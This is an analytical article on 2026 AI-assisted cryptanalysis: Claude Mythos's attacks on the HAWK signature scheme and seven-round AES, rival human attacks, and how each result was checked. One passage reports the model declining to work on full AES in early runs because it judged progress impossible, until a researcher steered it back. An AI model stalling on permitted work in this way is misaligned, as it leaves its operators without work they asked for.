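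The attack is short but not obvious. Van Gent's "modest" fairly describes how much new material it needed, but understates how hard it was to find. The people closest to the problem had not found it, and five papers in a row had used a different reversal.

### The Guessing Game

At least three other groups were attacking HAWK in the summer of 2026. The most ambitious attempt came from Ben Nelson and three researchers at Imperial College London, Joshua Limbrey, Cong Ling and Andrew Mendelsohn. On 25 June they posted *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, in which they claimed that an attacker could recover HAWK keys in polynomial time if four heuristics held. They did not claim that HAWK was broken, because they had not yet tested the heuristics.

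Their method, which they called a guessing game, started from the quaternion problem of 2025. The attacker disguises the public key again at random and checks whether the new version is unusually easy to solve. If it is, a known fast algorithm solves it. If not, the attacker tries again. Each try takes polynomial time, so the attack is fast only if the number of tries does not grow too quickly with the size of the key.

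The fourth heuristic was meant to guarantee this. The attack produces an object called an ideal and succeeds only if that ideal is of a special type. The authors argued that the ideal came from a pool of roughly n candidates, where n is the size of the key, and that at least one of them was of the right type, so the chance of success would be about one in n. But they had left out the fractional ideals, "of which there are many", and including them makes the chance far smaller.

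Saarinen found the problem by trying to build the attack. Over about 48 hours, he gave a few hundred prompts to two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and worked through the algorithm in small steps, testing each one. None of his 51 trials at size 16 succeeded, but that shows little by itself, because even the success rate he found at size 8 would have produced only a third of a success on average in 51 trials.

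The stronger evidence is the 360-fold growth in the class number, a count of the kinds of ideal. If it keeps growing like that, the chance that a random ideal is of the right type soon becomes negligible. Saarinen estimates, also heuristically, that the number of tries needed grows faster than exponentially.

On 30 June, five days after posting the paper, the authors updated its abstract to concede that the algorithm appears to take more than polynomial time, crediting discussions with Daniel Apon and Saarinen. They also reported that the other three heuristics had passed independent experimental tests. Saarinen (2026) published the experiments on 5 July in *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time*. He added a machine-checked argument that, under stated assumptions, no choice of details would make the running time polynomial.

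The Guessing Game used more elaborate number theory than Anthropic's attack and would have been a far greater advance if it had worked, but it failed. It shows that in June 2026 specialists were still looking for HAWK's weakness in quite a different place from where Anthropic's model found it.

At Eurocrypt 2026, Ling and his colleagues presented another approach, an algorithm that, Ling says, potentially reduces HAWK-512 key recovery to a structured lattice problem in 512 dimensions. After Anthropic's announcement, he wrote to NIST's mailing list, in a message that Saarinen reproduces, that "we were outpaced by AI in both cases". Anthropic's attack did overtake the Eurocrypt work, because it needs only 257 dimensions. But the Guessing Game failed because of an error that Saarinen and Apon could have found at any time, with or without AI models, and AI only made the test quick.

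### Two weaker attacks in July

Qtonic Quantum reports that, during the mailing-list discussion of Anthropic's attack, a researcher disclosed a separate attack on HAWK, made with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 and implemented with a coding agent. It used a different mathematical approach and was weaker than Anthropic's. The researcher was Hengyi Luo, whose 2024 paper introduced the symplectic automorphism. Luo's draft is dated 17 July.

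That is 11 days before Anthropic published, but HAWK's designers had received Anthropic's attack in June, so the date does not make Luo's the earlier discovery. It does suggest that Luo worked independently, because on 17 July only Anthropic, HAWK's designers and the people Anthropic had shown its attack in confidence knew of it.

Leiden University also mentions "a human" who reached similar results later in the week of the announcement, but gives no name. The paper that fits best is by Guilhem Mureau and Alice Pellet-Mary of the University of Bordeaux, although it has two authors. They submitted it to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new papers, on 30 July. Straznickas and Weis submitted theirs there on 3 August, so anyone going by archive dates alone would put the two discoveries in the wrong order.

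The Bordeaux attack also starts from the quaternion problem. Mureau and Pellet-Mary turn it into a problem of matching two lattices, each with 1,024 dimensions for HAWK-512. Part of the match is already known, and removing it leaves 768 dimensions. They then use a variant of Ducas's method, which again halves the number, to 385. They ran the last part of the attack successfully on versions a quarter the size of HAWK-256, and sometimes on versions half its size, where computing power limited them.

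Mureau and Pellet-Mary describe two other attacks announced on the mailing list. One is Anthropic's, and the other, almost certainly Luo's, needs 385 dimensions, the same as their own attack.

| Work | Date | Reported use of AI | Dimensions to handle at once for HAWK-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducas | 2023 | None | 513 (proved) |
| HAWK's designers | 2025 | None | 452 (estimated) |
| Van Gent and Pulles | June 2025 | None | 257 (estimated), given a hidden symmetry |
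| Straznickas and Weis | Sent to designers June 2026, published 28 July | Claude Mythos Preview | 257 (proved) |
| Luo | Draft of 17 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 385 |
| Mureau and Pellet-Mary | 30 July 2026 | None | 385 (proved) |

Leiden's phrase "similar results" overstates how close the Bordeaux attack comes to Anthropic's. Under the Core-SVP rule, the Bordeaux attack's 385 dimensions correspond to an exponent of about 112, which is about 20 bits below the previous 132. Anthropic's attack lowers the exponent to 75, a reduction of 57 bits.

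Mureau and Pellet-Mary went further in another respect, because the first part of their method applies to every two-component lattice over HAWK's number system. For most of these lattices, though, it loses the neat shape that makes the final halving possible. Their general result also depends on an old conjecture in number theory, which a recent preprint proves for all the sizes HAWK uses. A reader who wants to understand the whole family of problems, not just attack HAWK, might well learn more from their paper.

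### What near-simultaneous discovery says about novelty

Three successful attacks in about two months, after four years without one, are probably not a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that researchers had new results to build on and more reason to work on the problem. The quaternion paper and van Gent and Pulles's work both appeared in 2025, and in May 2026 NIST moved HAWK into the third round and asked for more analysis of this problem. The Guessing Game then drew more attention to it. In their update, Nelson and colleagues thank Pellet-Mary for her response, so she was thinking about attacks on HAWK at least a month before her own appeared. More capable AI models also became available to researchers at the same time.

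The attacks may also have more in common than their methods suggest. Mureau and Pellet-Mary find it striking that all three end in lattices of nearly the same shape, a grid stretched in some of its directions, and suspect "hidden similarities". Straznickas and Weis mention that their construction also works with complex conjugation, but less well, and that for HAWK-512 it then produces a lattice of 768 dimensions, the same size as the one in the Bordeaux attack. This does not prove that the two lattices are the same, but it is consistent with the Bordeaux attack being a weaker relative of Anthropic's, found by a different method.

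If so, HAWK would have lost security in the summer of 2026 even without Mythos. The Bordeaux attack would probably have taken HAWK-512 below NIST's level I threshold, which it had previously cleared by only seven bits. That makes one part of Anthropic's result, the discovery that HAWK's structure weakens it, look less remarkable.

The same comparison makes the halving look more original. Luo and the two Bordeaux authors are among the most experienced people on this problem, and one of the two groups used a leading AI model, but both groups stopped at 385 dimensions. Nobody else is known to have found the hidden symmetry that van Gent and Pulles had described, although they had explained how useful it would be.

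The Bordeaux attack's independence is also less clear than Leiden's account implies. Mureau and Pellet-Mary call the three attacks concurrent, and they probably started well before 28 July, since they could hardly have written a paper with full proofs and working code in two days. But when they finished it, they knew that HAWK had a weakness of this kind and that its designers had withdrawn the scheme. The case for independence is stronger for Luo's draft, which predates the announcement, but Luo had help from GPT-5.6. Neither is clear evidence of what human cryptanalysts would have found by themselves, or how soon.

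Qtonic Quantum takes Luo's attack as evidence that the ability is spreading beyond a single laboratory, since two unrelated teams with different models attacked the same scheme within weeks. That is reasonable, but the two teams differed in expertise. Luo had already found one overlooked symmetry in HAWK without any reported help from AI, and knew the problem as well as almost anyone. Anthropic got the stronger result even though its operator did not know lattice cryptography.

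## How serious and how new the AES attack is

HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme a day after Anthropic published the attacks. AES users don't have to change anything, and none of the cryptographers discussed here thinks otherwise. They disagree about what the AES result is worth as research. Aumasson considers it noteworthy regardless of how it was found, while Jon Callas, who co-designed the hash function Skein, doubts that a human could have gotten it published.

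### Earlier attacks on seven rounds

Cryptanalysts could already attack seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 by the early 2000s. Since then they have greatly reduced the resources that seven-round attacks need, but have made almost no progress in attacking more rounds.

Nasr and Carlini trace their attack to 2008, when Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk studied four rounds in the middle of AES. If one input byte to those rounds takes every possible value, an output byte can follow only a tiny fraction of the patterns a random function could produce. An attacker can list those patterns in a table beforehand and use it to test guesses about parts of the key. The original table needed 2^200 entries, far more than the 2^128 keys of AES-128, so it was useful only against versions with longer keys.

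In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir cut the table to 2^127 entries, and a variant of their attack took 2^116 operations. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean reduced the operation count to 2^99, which the new attack improves on.

That sequence leaves out impossible differential attacks, a rival family that eliminates wrong keys by finding pairs of messages that could not have occurred if a guessed key were right. Nasr and Carlini describe the 2010 attack as the first on seven-round AES-128 to beat trying every key, but it was only the first meet-in-the-middle attack to do so. *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, the slides of a short talk by Jean, Derbez and Fouque (2012), lists an impossible differential attack from 2008 that took 2^117.2 operations and another from 2010 that took 2^110.2. The full paper of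 2013, *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES*, also says that the earlier meet-in-the-middle attack was no better than its rival.

| Year | Type of attack on seven rounds | Chosen plaintexts | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Impossible differential | 2^112.2 | 2^117.2 |
| 2010 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2010 | Impossible differential | 2^106.2 | 2^110.2 |
| 2013 | Meet-in-the-middle | 2^105 | 2^99 |
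| 2026 | Meet-in-the-middle, with the new idea | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 |

The 2013 paper reduced the work by about 11 bits compared with the best earlier attack of either kind, and it needed slightly less data. The 2026 attack reduces the work by 8 to 10 bits and needs the same amount of data. It is a respectable advance after a gap of 13 years, though somewhat smaller than the previous one.

### Why the speed-up hardly helps an attacker

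The new attack reduces the attacker's computation, but the main obstacle is the amount of data required. Like the 2013 attack, it needs 2^105 chosen messages, which would take 20 trillion years to stream in Denis's example.

Encrypting those messages takes 64 times as much computation as the 2013 attack's entire key search. If the victim's encryptions are counted, the new attack reduces the total computation by only about 1.5%. Nasr and Carlini themselves say that the overall complexity has not improved because data is still the bottleneck.

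They also describe a version designed to reduce whichever of time, data and memory is largest. It uses 480 tables instead of one, so the attacker needs fewer messages. The best such compromise from 2013 needed about 2^99 of its largest resource, and the new one needs 2^96.3, an improvement of about 6.5 times, or 4.3 times without one of the assumptions behind it. These figures are a better measure than 200 or 800 of how much closer a seven-round attack has come to being feasible. Even the smaller amount of data would take 43 billion years to stream at a terabyte a second, about three times the age of the universe.

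The computation alone would also make the attack infeasible. A million computers, each doing the equivalent of a billion AES encryptions a second, would need 20 million years for the 2013 attack and between 24,000 and 100,000 years for the new one. Both attacks succeed only about 63% of the time.

Cryptanalysts study attacks that assume so much because a cipher that withstands a privileged attacker should also withstand a realistic one. Sun, List and Zhang (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Transferability of Chosen- to Known-plaintext Attacks* that cryptanalysts often let the attacker choose the data because this gives the attacker more freedom. Nobody proposes to collect the 2^105 messages, which are part of an exercise in measuring the cipher's strength.

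### Why the range is 200 to 800

The new idea cuts the number of comparisons the attack makes with its table from 2^96 to 2^88, a factor of 256. The overall speed-up differs from 256 because the work per comparison also changes.

Before each comparison, the attacker condenses 256 encrypted messages into a short summary called a fingerprint. Nasr and Carlini measure the work in table lookups. A comparison in the 2013 attack took 1,280 lookups. The obvious way to compute the new fingerprint takes about half a million lookups, which would have made the whole attack slower than the 2013 one.

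With one shortcut, the number of lookups per comparison drops to about 1,690. That is about a third more than in 2013, but the attack needs 256 times fewer comparisons, so it is about 194 times faster. Further shortcuts reduce the number to about 395, making the attack about 830 times faster than the 2013 one. Anthropic rounds these speedups to 200 and 800.

The lower number is safer to quote. Nasr and Carlini recommend it to any reader who distrusts detailed operation counts, because the additional shortcuts rely on operations for which the usual counting method estimates the work only very roughly. Some of those shortcuts would also speed up the 2013 attack, so the higher number partly reflects comparing an optimized attack with an unoptimized one.

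Green doubted the speed-up for a more basic reason. Because nobody can run either attack, he thought it unclear how much of the gain would remain if someone worked out all the details. Nasr and Carlini partly answer this by timing the main repeated steps of both attacks on the same machine and multiplying the times by the number of repetitions each attack needs. By this measure, the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster than a version of the 2013 attack that uses the same general shortcuts as the new one.

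Timing the parts suggests that the gain is real on an ordinary processor but smaller than the headline range, partly because the timed program left out one of the shortcuts. In the comparison, general tuning contributes a factor of about three, and the new idea contributes the remaining factor of 115.

Many modern processors have built-in AES instructions that encrypt about 35 times faster than ordinary software. Nasr and Carlini calculate that the attack takes as long as 2^90.4 software encryptions, or 2^95.5 encryptions with the built-in instructions. An attacker trying every key would use those instructions, so on these processors the attack's advantage over brute force is about six bits smaller than the figure of 2^89.3 implies.

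### The full cipher

The best attack on all ten rounds dates from 2011 and gains about two bits. It effectively tries every key but shares some of the work between keys. According to Jean and colleagues, it takes 2^126.2 operations, which would take the million computers about three million billion years. Nasr and Carlini still cite it as the best attack in 2026.

The same 2012 slides show how steeply the number of operations rises after seven rounds. The new attack they present on seven rounds of AES-128 took 2^99 operations, but the best attack on eight rounds took 2^125.3 and was another way of sharing work while trying every key. The slides' own method took 2^172 on eight rounds of AES-192, which has a longer key. An attack on AES-128 is pointless above 2^128 operations, so cutting ten bits from a figure like 2^172 would not make it useful.

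Nasr and Carlini conclude that an attacker cannot repeat the new trick to remove a second guess. The trick works on one unknown byte of the key because only a single substitution step separates that byte from the point where the two halves of the attack meet. They explain that every other unknown byte also passes through the step that mixes bytes in groups of four, which destroys the pattern the trick needs.

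The security margin of the real cipher therefore stays at three rounds.

### What the cryptographers made of it

Green expected the words "attack on AES" to cause more alarm than the HAWK result, and told his readers that the AES result was "much, much less interesting". He calls it a modest constant-factor improvement. The AES attack gains a fixed eight to ten bits against one weakened version of the cipher, while the HAWK attack removes more bits of security as the keys get longer. He still finds the technique interesting, and thinks it is the kind of small advance that pleases scientists.

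Denis reaches a similar verdict in *An improved attack on 7-round AES*, telling readers not to panic and calling the work "a clever incremental result". Anthropic is less consistent. In its summary, it counts both attacks among "substantial research advances", but in its conclusion it describes both as expected, because researchers had attacked reduced versions of AES many times before.

The harshest judgement came from Callas (2026) in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a reply to a question on a cryptography mailing list about a newspaper report of the findings. He said that the attack was real but no big deal, and that nobody would collect 2^105 messages "in our space-time continuum". He compared the model to a dog that plays checkers, which is amazing even though it always loses. He thought journals and conferences would not have accepted the result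 from a human.

He is probably wrong about that. Eurocrypt, one of the field's main conferences, published the 2013 attack, which covered the same seven rounds and had the same impossible data requirement. Callas also compares the new attack unfavourably with an older one that he remembers as needing about 2^100 operations against full AES-256. He almost certainly means an attack that requires encryptions under several related keys. That is a much more generous assumption than a single unknown key, and the older attack is on a different version of AES.

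Aumasson agrees with Callas that the result poses no threat to AES, and adds that it is no surprise. But he considers it noteworthy because new cryptanalytic results on AES are rare. Researchers do publish on weakened AES quite often, though. *Key-Independent Secret-Key Distinguisher for 7-Round AES* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, appeared in May 2026. It presents a distinguisher, which is a way to tell a cipher's output from random data, usually without finding the key. Faster ways to find the key of seven-round AES-128 are much less common. Nasr and Carlini beat a record for an attack with 2^105 messages that had stood since 2013.

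Aumasson also suggests that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on reduced AES, or any attack on the full cipher, may matter more than what it found. If a very capable model searches hard and finds only a small improvement, that is some evidence that no large one is easy to find.

Claude Mythos produced no attack on full AES, but how strongly this supports the cipher's security depends on how hard the model searched. Anthropic reports that in early runs the model would not work on the problem because it judged progress impossible, and the researcher had to keep steering it back. A search that starts from that assumption may miss attacks. Anthropic also describes work on only five, six and seven rounds. If nobody asked the model to attack all ten, the lack of a full attack is weak evidence that none exists. The case for full AES still rests mainly on 25 years of failed attempts by people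 to break it.

Results from other companies so far fit the same pattern. On 2 December 2026 Meta announced AI-assisted work on AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that the work extended a statistical test of a weakened version from two rounds to four and found no weakness in the full-strength cipher.

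### The idea behind the Möbius Bridge

The model avoided the 256-way guess with a technique it named the Möbius Bridge. The attacker still has to recover the missing key byte, but can do so later, only once, and with little computation.

The trick is to find a fingerprint that is the same whatever the unknown byte is. For example, adding an unknown number to every entry in the list 3, 7, 12 doesn't change the gaps between entries. If the number is 5, the list becomes 8, 12, 17, and the gaps are still 4 and 5. Anyone who records only the gaps can therefore recognise the list without guessing the number. Multiplying every entry by another unknown number changes the gaps, but their ratio is still 4 to 5.

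Something similar happens in AES because of how its designers built the substitution table. In many ciphers that table looks random. The AES table replaces each byte by its inverse in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a simple linear step and adds a constant. Nasr and Carlini note that the designers chose this structure because it gives provably strong resistance to differential cryptanalysis, a major type of attack that tracks how differences between messages spread. The structure also showed that they had not hidden a weakness in an arbitrary-looking table. But it also makes the unknown key byte change the attacker's data in an orderly way, so a suitable fingerprint can stay the same despite the change.

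Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir had done something very similar in 2010, at the other end of the attack. The unknown byte there only shuffles the attacker's list, so that 3, 7, 12 might become 12, 3, 7. They recorded how often each value appeared and ignored the order, which removed another 256-way guess. Nasr and Carlini present their idea as the counterpart to this one.

The general strategy was 16 years old. The model added a way to apply it to a byte whose effect is much more complicated than a shuffle, along with the shortcuts that made it worthwhile. It found two fingerprints that work. One cancels out the unknown by taking ratios, as in the example above, and the other converts every list to a standard form before comparing. The second takes less computation and distinguishes better between right and wrong guesses.

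### The cross-ratio paper

*The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) improves the same 2013 attack and also exploits the inversion in the substitution table. Four academics in China and Singapore submitted it to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement.

In geometry, the cross-ratio of four numbers a, b, c and d is (a − c)(b − d) divided by (a − d)(b − c). For 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 4/3. It stays the same if all four numbers are replaced by their inverses, here 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or if the same amount is added to each. AES adds an unknown key byte and uses a table that inverts bytes, and neither operation changes the cross-ratio.

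The model named its bridge after Möbius transformations, the operations that always preserve the cross-ratio. The two groups therefore relied on the same mathematical fact and used it to make comparisons with the table more efficient.

Bao and colleagues claim to save both time and memory in building and using the table. Nasr and Carlini claim to save only time with their main attack. The abstract of the cross-ratio paper does not quantify its savings, so it does not show which attack is faster.

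The paper also goes beyond the 2013 attack. It describes a special case of the cross-ratio property that gives three-round distinguishers that use less data, and a separate structural property that gives a new four-round distinguisher. The paper says its methods should work on similar ciphers. It also says, as everyone else does, that the full AES is safe.

They almost certainly did most of this work independently. Four people could hardly have developed three techniques and written them up in one day. None of the four is among the six cryptographers whom Nasr and Carlini thank for reading an early draft. They also write in the abstract that the usefulness of these properties outside purely algebraic attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined", which would be odd if they had just read Anthropic's paper. The announcement may still have prompted them to submit when they did.

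The work by Bao and colleagues is better evidence of what people can do than the human attack on HAWK from the same week. On HAWK, Mureau and Pellet-Mary took a different approach from Mythos and found a considerably weaker attack. Bao and colleagues found the same weak point as Mythos in the same AES attack and used closely related mathematics on it. It is unclear from the abstract whether they also used AI models. If they did not, specialists independently reached the central idea at about the same time as Mythos.

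### A property known since the 2000s

Cryptographers had known for more than 20 years that inversion in AES preserves the cross-ratio. Jackson and Murphy (2005), in *Projective Aspects of the AES Inversion*, studied the AES table using projective geometry, the branch of mathematics that includes the cross-ratio. They credit Kazumaro Aoki and Serge Vaudenay with an earlier discussion of it, presented at a conference in 2003.

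The property describes a single inversion, but every round of AES performs 16 of them and mixes the results. Jackson and Murphy wrote that the challenge in building an attack was to combine the properties of several inversions, and that the subject deserved further study.

Neither July 2026 paper needed to solve that problem to improve the 2013 attack. The table covers the middle rounds, and guesses about the key remove most of the cipher outside them. At one point, a single inversion remains between the attacker's data and the table. An old fact about one inversion is enough to get past it, but would not be enough to get through another full round.

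That place in the attack did not exist in 2005. Demirci and Selçuk published their method in 2008, and the version with 2^99 operations dates from 2013. From then on, anyone who knew both the geometry of the table and the details of the attack could have combined them. Nobody published the combination for 13 years, although researchers studied this family of attacks closely. Nasr and Carlini mention that Derbez and Fouque automated the search for such attacks in 2013. Their program did not find a seven-round attack that used 2^105 messages and fewer than 2^99 operations, presumably because it calculated which bytes an attacker must guess but did not analyze the algebra inside the table.

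Specialists had little reason to pursue the idea, because it saves computation in an attack whose bottleneck is data. The long delay is therefore not strong evidence that the idea was difficult. Mythos pursued it because an Anthropic researcher insisted on something worth publishing. According to the reasoning record that Anthropic published, the model's brief was to "Invent a game" and to look for a measurement that earlier cryptanalysts had never thought to make.

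Claude Mythos found a new use for a known property. Nasr and Carlini cite neither Jackson and Murphy nor Aoki and Vaudenay, and they present the Möbius Bridge as their primary contribution, so a reader who knows only their paper would overestimate how much of the mathematics was new. The model may well have learned the property from its training data, or it may have rederived it from the definition of the table, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Either way, its original contribution was finding where the property could be applied and making it efficient enough to use. Bao and colleagues, who specialise in this kind of cryptanalysis, thought much the same observation worth a paper of their own.

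## How far each result has been checked

Nobody can run the attack on seven-round AES, and nobody has run the HAWK attack on a version meant for real use. Confidence in both results therefore depends partly on other evidence, which varies a good deal in strength.

The most convincing evidence is an attack that runs. If a program recovers a secret key, anyone can confirm the key is right by signing a message with it, without understanding the method. But a successful run shows only that the attack works at sizes a computer can handle. A written proof can cover every size, though its readers may overlook an error. In a computer-checked proof, written in a language such as Lean, software checks every step, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one they need. Tests of parts of an attack, or of small versions, give the weakest support, because a fault may appear only when the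 whole attack runs at full size.

| | HAWK | Seven-round AES-128 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that runs | Yes, for two HAWK-256 public keys | No |
| Written proof | The method recovers a key at every power-of-two size from four upwards | A correct guess produces a match in the table |
| Computer-checked proof | None described | A limit on false matches under idealised conditions |
| Tests of parts or small versions | Key recovery at four smaller sizes | A toy cipher, planted keys and randomness tests |

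### HAWK

Straznickas and Weis attacked two HAWK-256 public keys made with the official key generator, and every attempt succeeded. They attacked one of the public keys twice and got two different secret keys, both of which passed the official software's signing test. Both can be valid because many secret keys fit the same public key.

Anthropic released the program, and The Hacker News points out that it can also generate and test fresh HAWK-256 keys, so sceptics don't have to trust that the two original keys were typical. The program also recovers keys at sizes 16, 32, 64 and 128 on a single processor core, taking 0.7 seconds for size 16 and 8.6 minutes for size 128. HAWK-256 takes about 2,500 times as much processor time as size 128. Straznickas and Weis have not attempted HAWK-512.

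Unlike the proof, the program uses faster, heuristic methods to find short vectors and takes two shortcuts in the last stage. The run shows that an attacker can recover a HAWK-256 key within hours. The proof covers every power-of-two size, but not the program's heuristic methods.

Neither of them directly tests the figure of 2^108 gates for HAWK-512, which also depends on a model of how much computation one search takes. HAWK's designers used the same model, so an error in it would probably shift their estimate in the same direction.

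The run and the proof share the central idea of a second lattice in which a short vector reveals a hidden symmetry. A script released with the program checks the main statements about that lattice exactly, on random keys of size up to 32. Any mistake in the proof of those statements would have to leave them true for every key tested.

The best outside evidence is that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack, since they had good reason to look for a mistake and weeks to do it. "This time, an attack succeeded," Ducas told Leiden University.

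Daniel Apon also checked the mathematics and reported on NIST's mailing list that it was correct. Qtonic Quantum mentions his reply without naming him and does not say how he did the check.

Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a rerun of the HAWK-256 key recovery. This matters less than it would for most results, because a rerun takes only a few hours on one large server, and the smaller sizes need only a single core, so others would soon have exposed a program that didn't work. The designers' confirmation is also stronger evidence than a rerun would be, because it covers the reasoning as well as the output.

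### What the AES tests cover

The AES attack needs 2^105 chosen messages and a table with about 2^89 entries, which is too large to run in full, so Nasr and Carlini had to support its parts separately. For the attack to work, a correct guess at part of the key must produce a fingerprint that is in the table, or the attacker will miss the key. Wrong guesses must almost never produce a fingerprint in the table, or the attacker will spend the time saved on sorting out false matches.

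They prove the first by ordinary algebra and say they are extremely confident in it. Its one exception affects one reference message in 256. The attacker discards those messages, and the estimate of the resources the attack needs allows for this.

It is harder to establish that the attack rejects wrong keys. In an overview early in the paper, Nasr and Carlini say they have a Lean proof that it will do so with high probability. Later they are more careful: "We cannot directly prove the property that we actually need."

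The Lean proof applies to 255 bytes chosen uniformly at random. The chance that their full fingerprint is in a given table is at most the number of table entries divided by 2^200. For 2^88 lookups in a table of 2^89 entries, the expected number of false matches is at most 2^-23, or about one in eight million.

The Lean proof rules out a hidden defect in the full fingerprint, but it doesn't limit the number of false matches in the attack as designed. To save memory, the attack stores only 13 bytes of each fingerprint, which makes false matches far more common. Nasr and Carlini put the rate at about one in 2^12 lookups, so the attacker should expect something like 2^76 false matches and must remove them with a second test. The proof also assumes that a wrong guess produces bytes that look uniformly random. Cryptanalysts have relied on that assumption in this family of attacks since at least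 2010, but nobody has proved it.

Nasr and Carlini rely on measurements for their claim that a fingerprint carries enough information for the attack, which needs 97 bits. They generated three billion random inputs and counted how often the first few bytes of two fingerprints agreed. The sample could test only about seven bytes, and for those the result was close to what they expected. Extrapolated to all 13 bytes, it implies that a fingerprint carries about 101 bits.

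The same kind of test exposed a fault in the first of the two fingerprints the model devised. In one variant, the first six bytes almost completely determined the seventh, which left about 85 bits when the attack needed 91. This is one reason the final version uses the other fingerprint.

This is encouraging because it shows that the tests could catch a real error. It also shows that they could miss one, because most of the loss appeared only at the seventh byte, and a sample of three billion gives almost no information about the last six bytes of the final fingerprint. A loss of similar size there would exceed the four spare bits.

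They also tested wrong guesses on real AES. For one random key, they tried all 4.3 billion combinations of four of the key bytes that the attacker has to guess. Only the correct combination matched all 13 bytes of the true fingerprint, and no wrong one matched more than five. The numbers of partial matches were close to what chance would produce.

### The toy cipher and the planted keys

Two further experiments test whether the parts work together. In one, Nasr and Carlini ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with seven rounds and a 24-bit key. This version has four cells of six bits each, whereas AES has 16 cells of eight bits. Building the full table of about 71 billion entries took 77 minutes on 32 processor cores. The attack then recovered all eight keys they tried, each in 45 to 134 seconds.

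The attack found eight keys from 14 sets of messages. As expected, it found no key from the other six sets, which happened not to contain the kind of message pair it needs. It also needed 64 times fewer lookups than the 2013 method would. This is the correct factor for a cipher with six-bit cells, because an unknown cell has 64 possible values, compared with 256 for an eight-bit cell.

The attack on this cipher is much slower than trying all 17 million keys, so the experiment doesn't show whether it saves time on AES. It does show that the steps work together and that the attacker can still find the key without the guess.

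The other experiment used full-size AES-128 with seven rounds. Nasr and Carlini tested 50 random keys and recovered all 50, but skipped the two parts of the attack that are infeasible to run. They used their knowledge of the key to pick a suitable pair of messages, which would otherwise take 2^105 encryptions to find. They also built only the correct table entry and added decoys in place of the rest.

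The attack succeeded in all 50 trials, which is good evidence that it identifies the right key when it tries that key. It might still fail occasionally, since a method that failed on one key in 20 would have about an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50.

The experiment provides much less evidence about wrong keys. None of its roughly 1.7 million lookups produced a false match, but with only about 17 million decoys in the table, even a much worse fingerprint would almost certainly have produced none. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge this limit and refer readers to the randomness tests.

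No experiment combines real AES with a full table, so the speed-up still depends on the assumption about wrong guesses and on a count of operations. Anyone who accepts the 2013 attack, which nobody has run either, has already accepted most of this reasoning, except for the new fingerprint. The new fingerprint discards information that the old one kept, and the 13 years of experience with the earlier attack don't cover that change.

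Six specialists commented on an early draft, including all three designers of the 2010 attack and two of the three behind the 2013 attack, so they were well placed to notice a mistake. Nasr and Carlini thank them for comments but don't say that the specialists verified the result. Anthropic says more generally that it consulted academics to confirm its findings. No later independent check of the attack's details appears to have been published. The separate cross-ratio paper by Bao and colleagues supports the central idea but doesn't confirm Anthropic's operation count.

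### Whether verification is now the bottleneck

Matthew Green argues on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that checking results, rather than producing them, now limits what AI can contribute to cryptanalysis. Advanced models have given him surprising answers to questions he had been thinking about for years, but he finds them much better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones.

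Green says an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check because anyone can run the code. A speed-up like the AES result is harder to check. A Lean proof can help, but its value depends on the theorem's wording, which often takes a human expert to judge. He concludes that the need for people to check results will slow progress for a while, except where an attack is devastating enough to demonstrate.

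The AES work supports most of this. The model took about a week to find the attack, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Nasr and Carlini report that the model spent tens of hours on the core idea, while they spent hundreds of hours on validation. Their Lean theorem also illustrates Green's point about wording. It is correct, but a reader who saw only the overview would think it proved more than it does.

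The model's 60 hours of work on HAWK included verification. Anthropic says it is "much more confident" in its preliminary attack on 13 rounds of the cipher LEA because the attack runs. A successful run shows that the attack works, but Anthropic still has to establish how well, such as by finding out why some keys are harder to recover.

The month is probably longer than such a check has to take. Neither researcher was a cryptographer, and Anthropic's total of several hundred hours includes learning the subject and preparing the paper. Specialists would have needed less time, but there are few of them and they have other work.

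Green's claim about convincing false results is harder to test. He gives no count, and Anthropic doesn't say how many plausible but wrong attacks its researchers rejected. The two published attacks are ones they didn't reject, so they can't show how common the failures were.

Models can also speed up checking. Saarinen used them to refute the human-written Guessing Game paper. In August 2026 he also examined Daniel Simon's claim of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm, if correct, could threaten the lattice schemes that NIST has standardised. Saarinen could formalise the algorithm but not the proof, because at least two of its supporting lemmas looked wrong. By his talk on 16 August, ten days after the claim appeared, three other researchers had published a paper arguing that the algorithm does not solve the problem.

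That is fast, but not clearly faster than before. In April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed a quantum attack on the main problem behind lattice cryptography, and two readers separately found the fatal error within eight days. The consultant Marin Ivezic recalls that case in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (2026) and argues that such independent confirmations may now be weaker evidence.

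Ivezic's reasoning is that a second reader helps mainly by catching mistakes the first one overlooked. If both rely on the same model, they may unknowingly miss the same things. His main example is a pair of papers on quantum encryption that appeared about three hours apart in July 2026. The teams had worked separately and used GPT-5.6 in very different ways, but arrived at the same construction and proof strategy.

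Ivezic admits that those teams agreed on a correct answer, which may have been the natural one. The example doesn't show that they would have overlooked the same mistake. He answers the objection that human experts share teachers and habits of thought by saying that they still tend to go wrong at different points. Nobody has yet measured whether this is less true of people who use the same model.

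Nasr and Carlini designed the checks on the AES attack but asked a language model to carry them out, so a mistake by the model could in principle have affected both the attack and the tests. Their code is public, so others can look for such a mistake. The HAWK attack is less exposed to this problem because a recovered key can be tested directly by signing messages with it. As a precaution, Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work, since their training differs.

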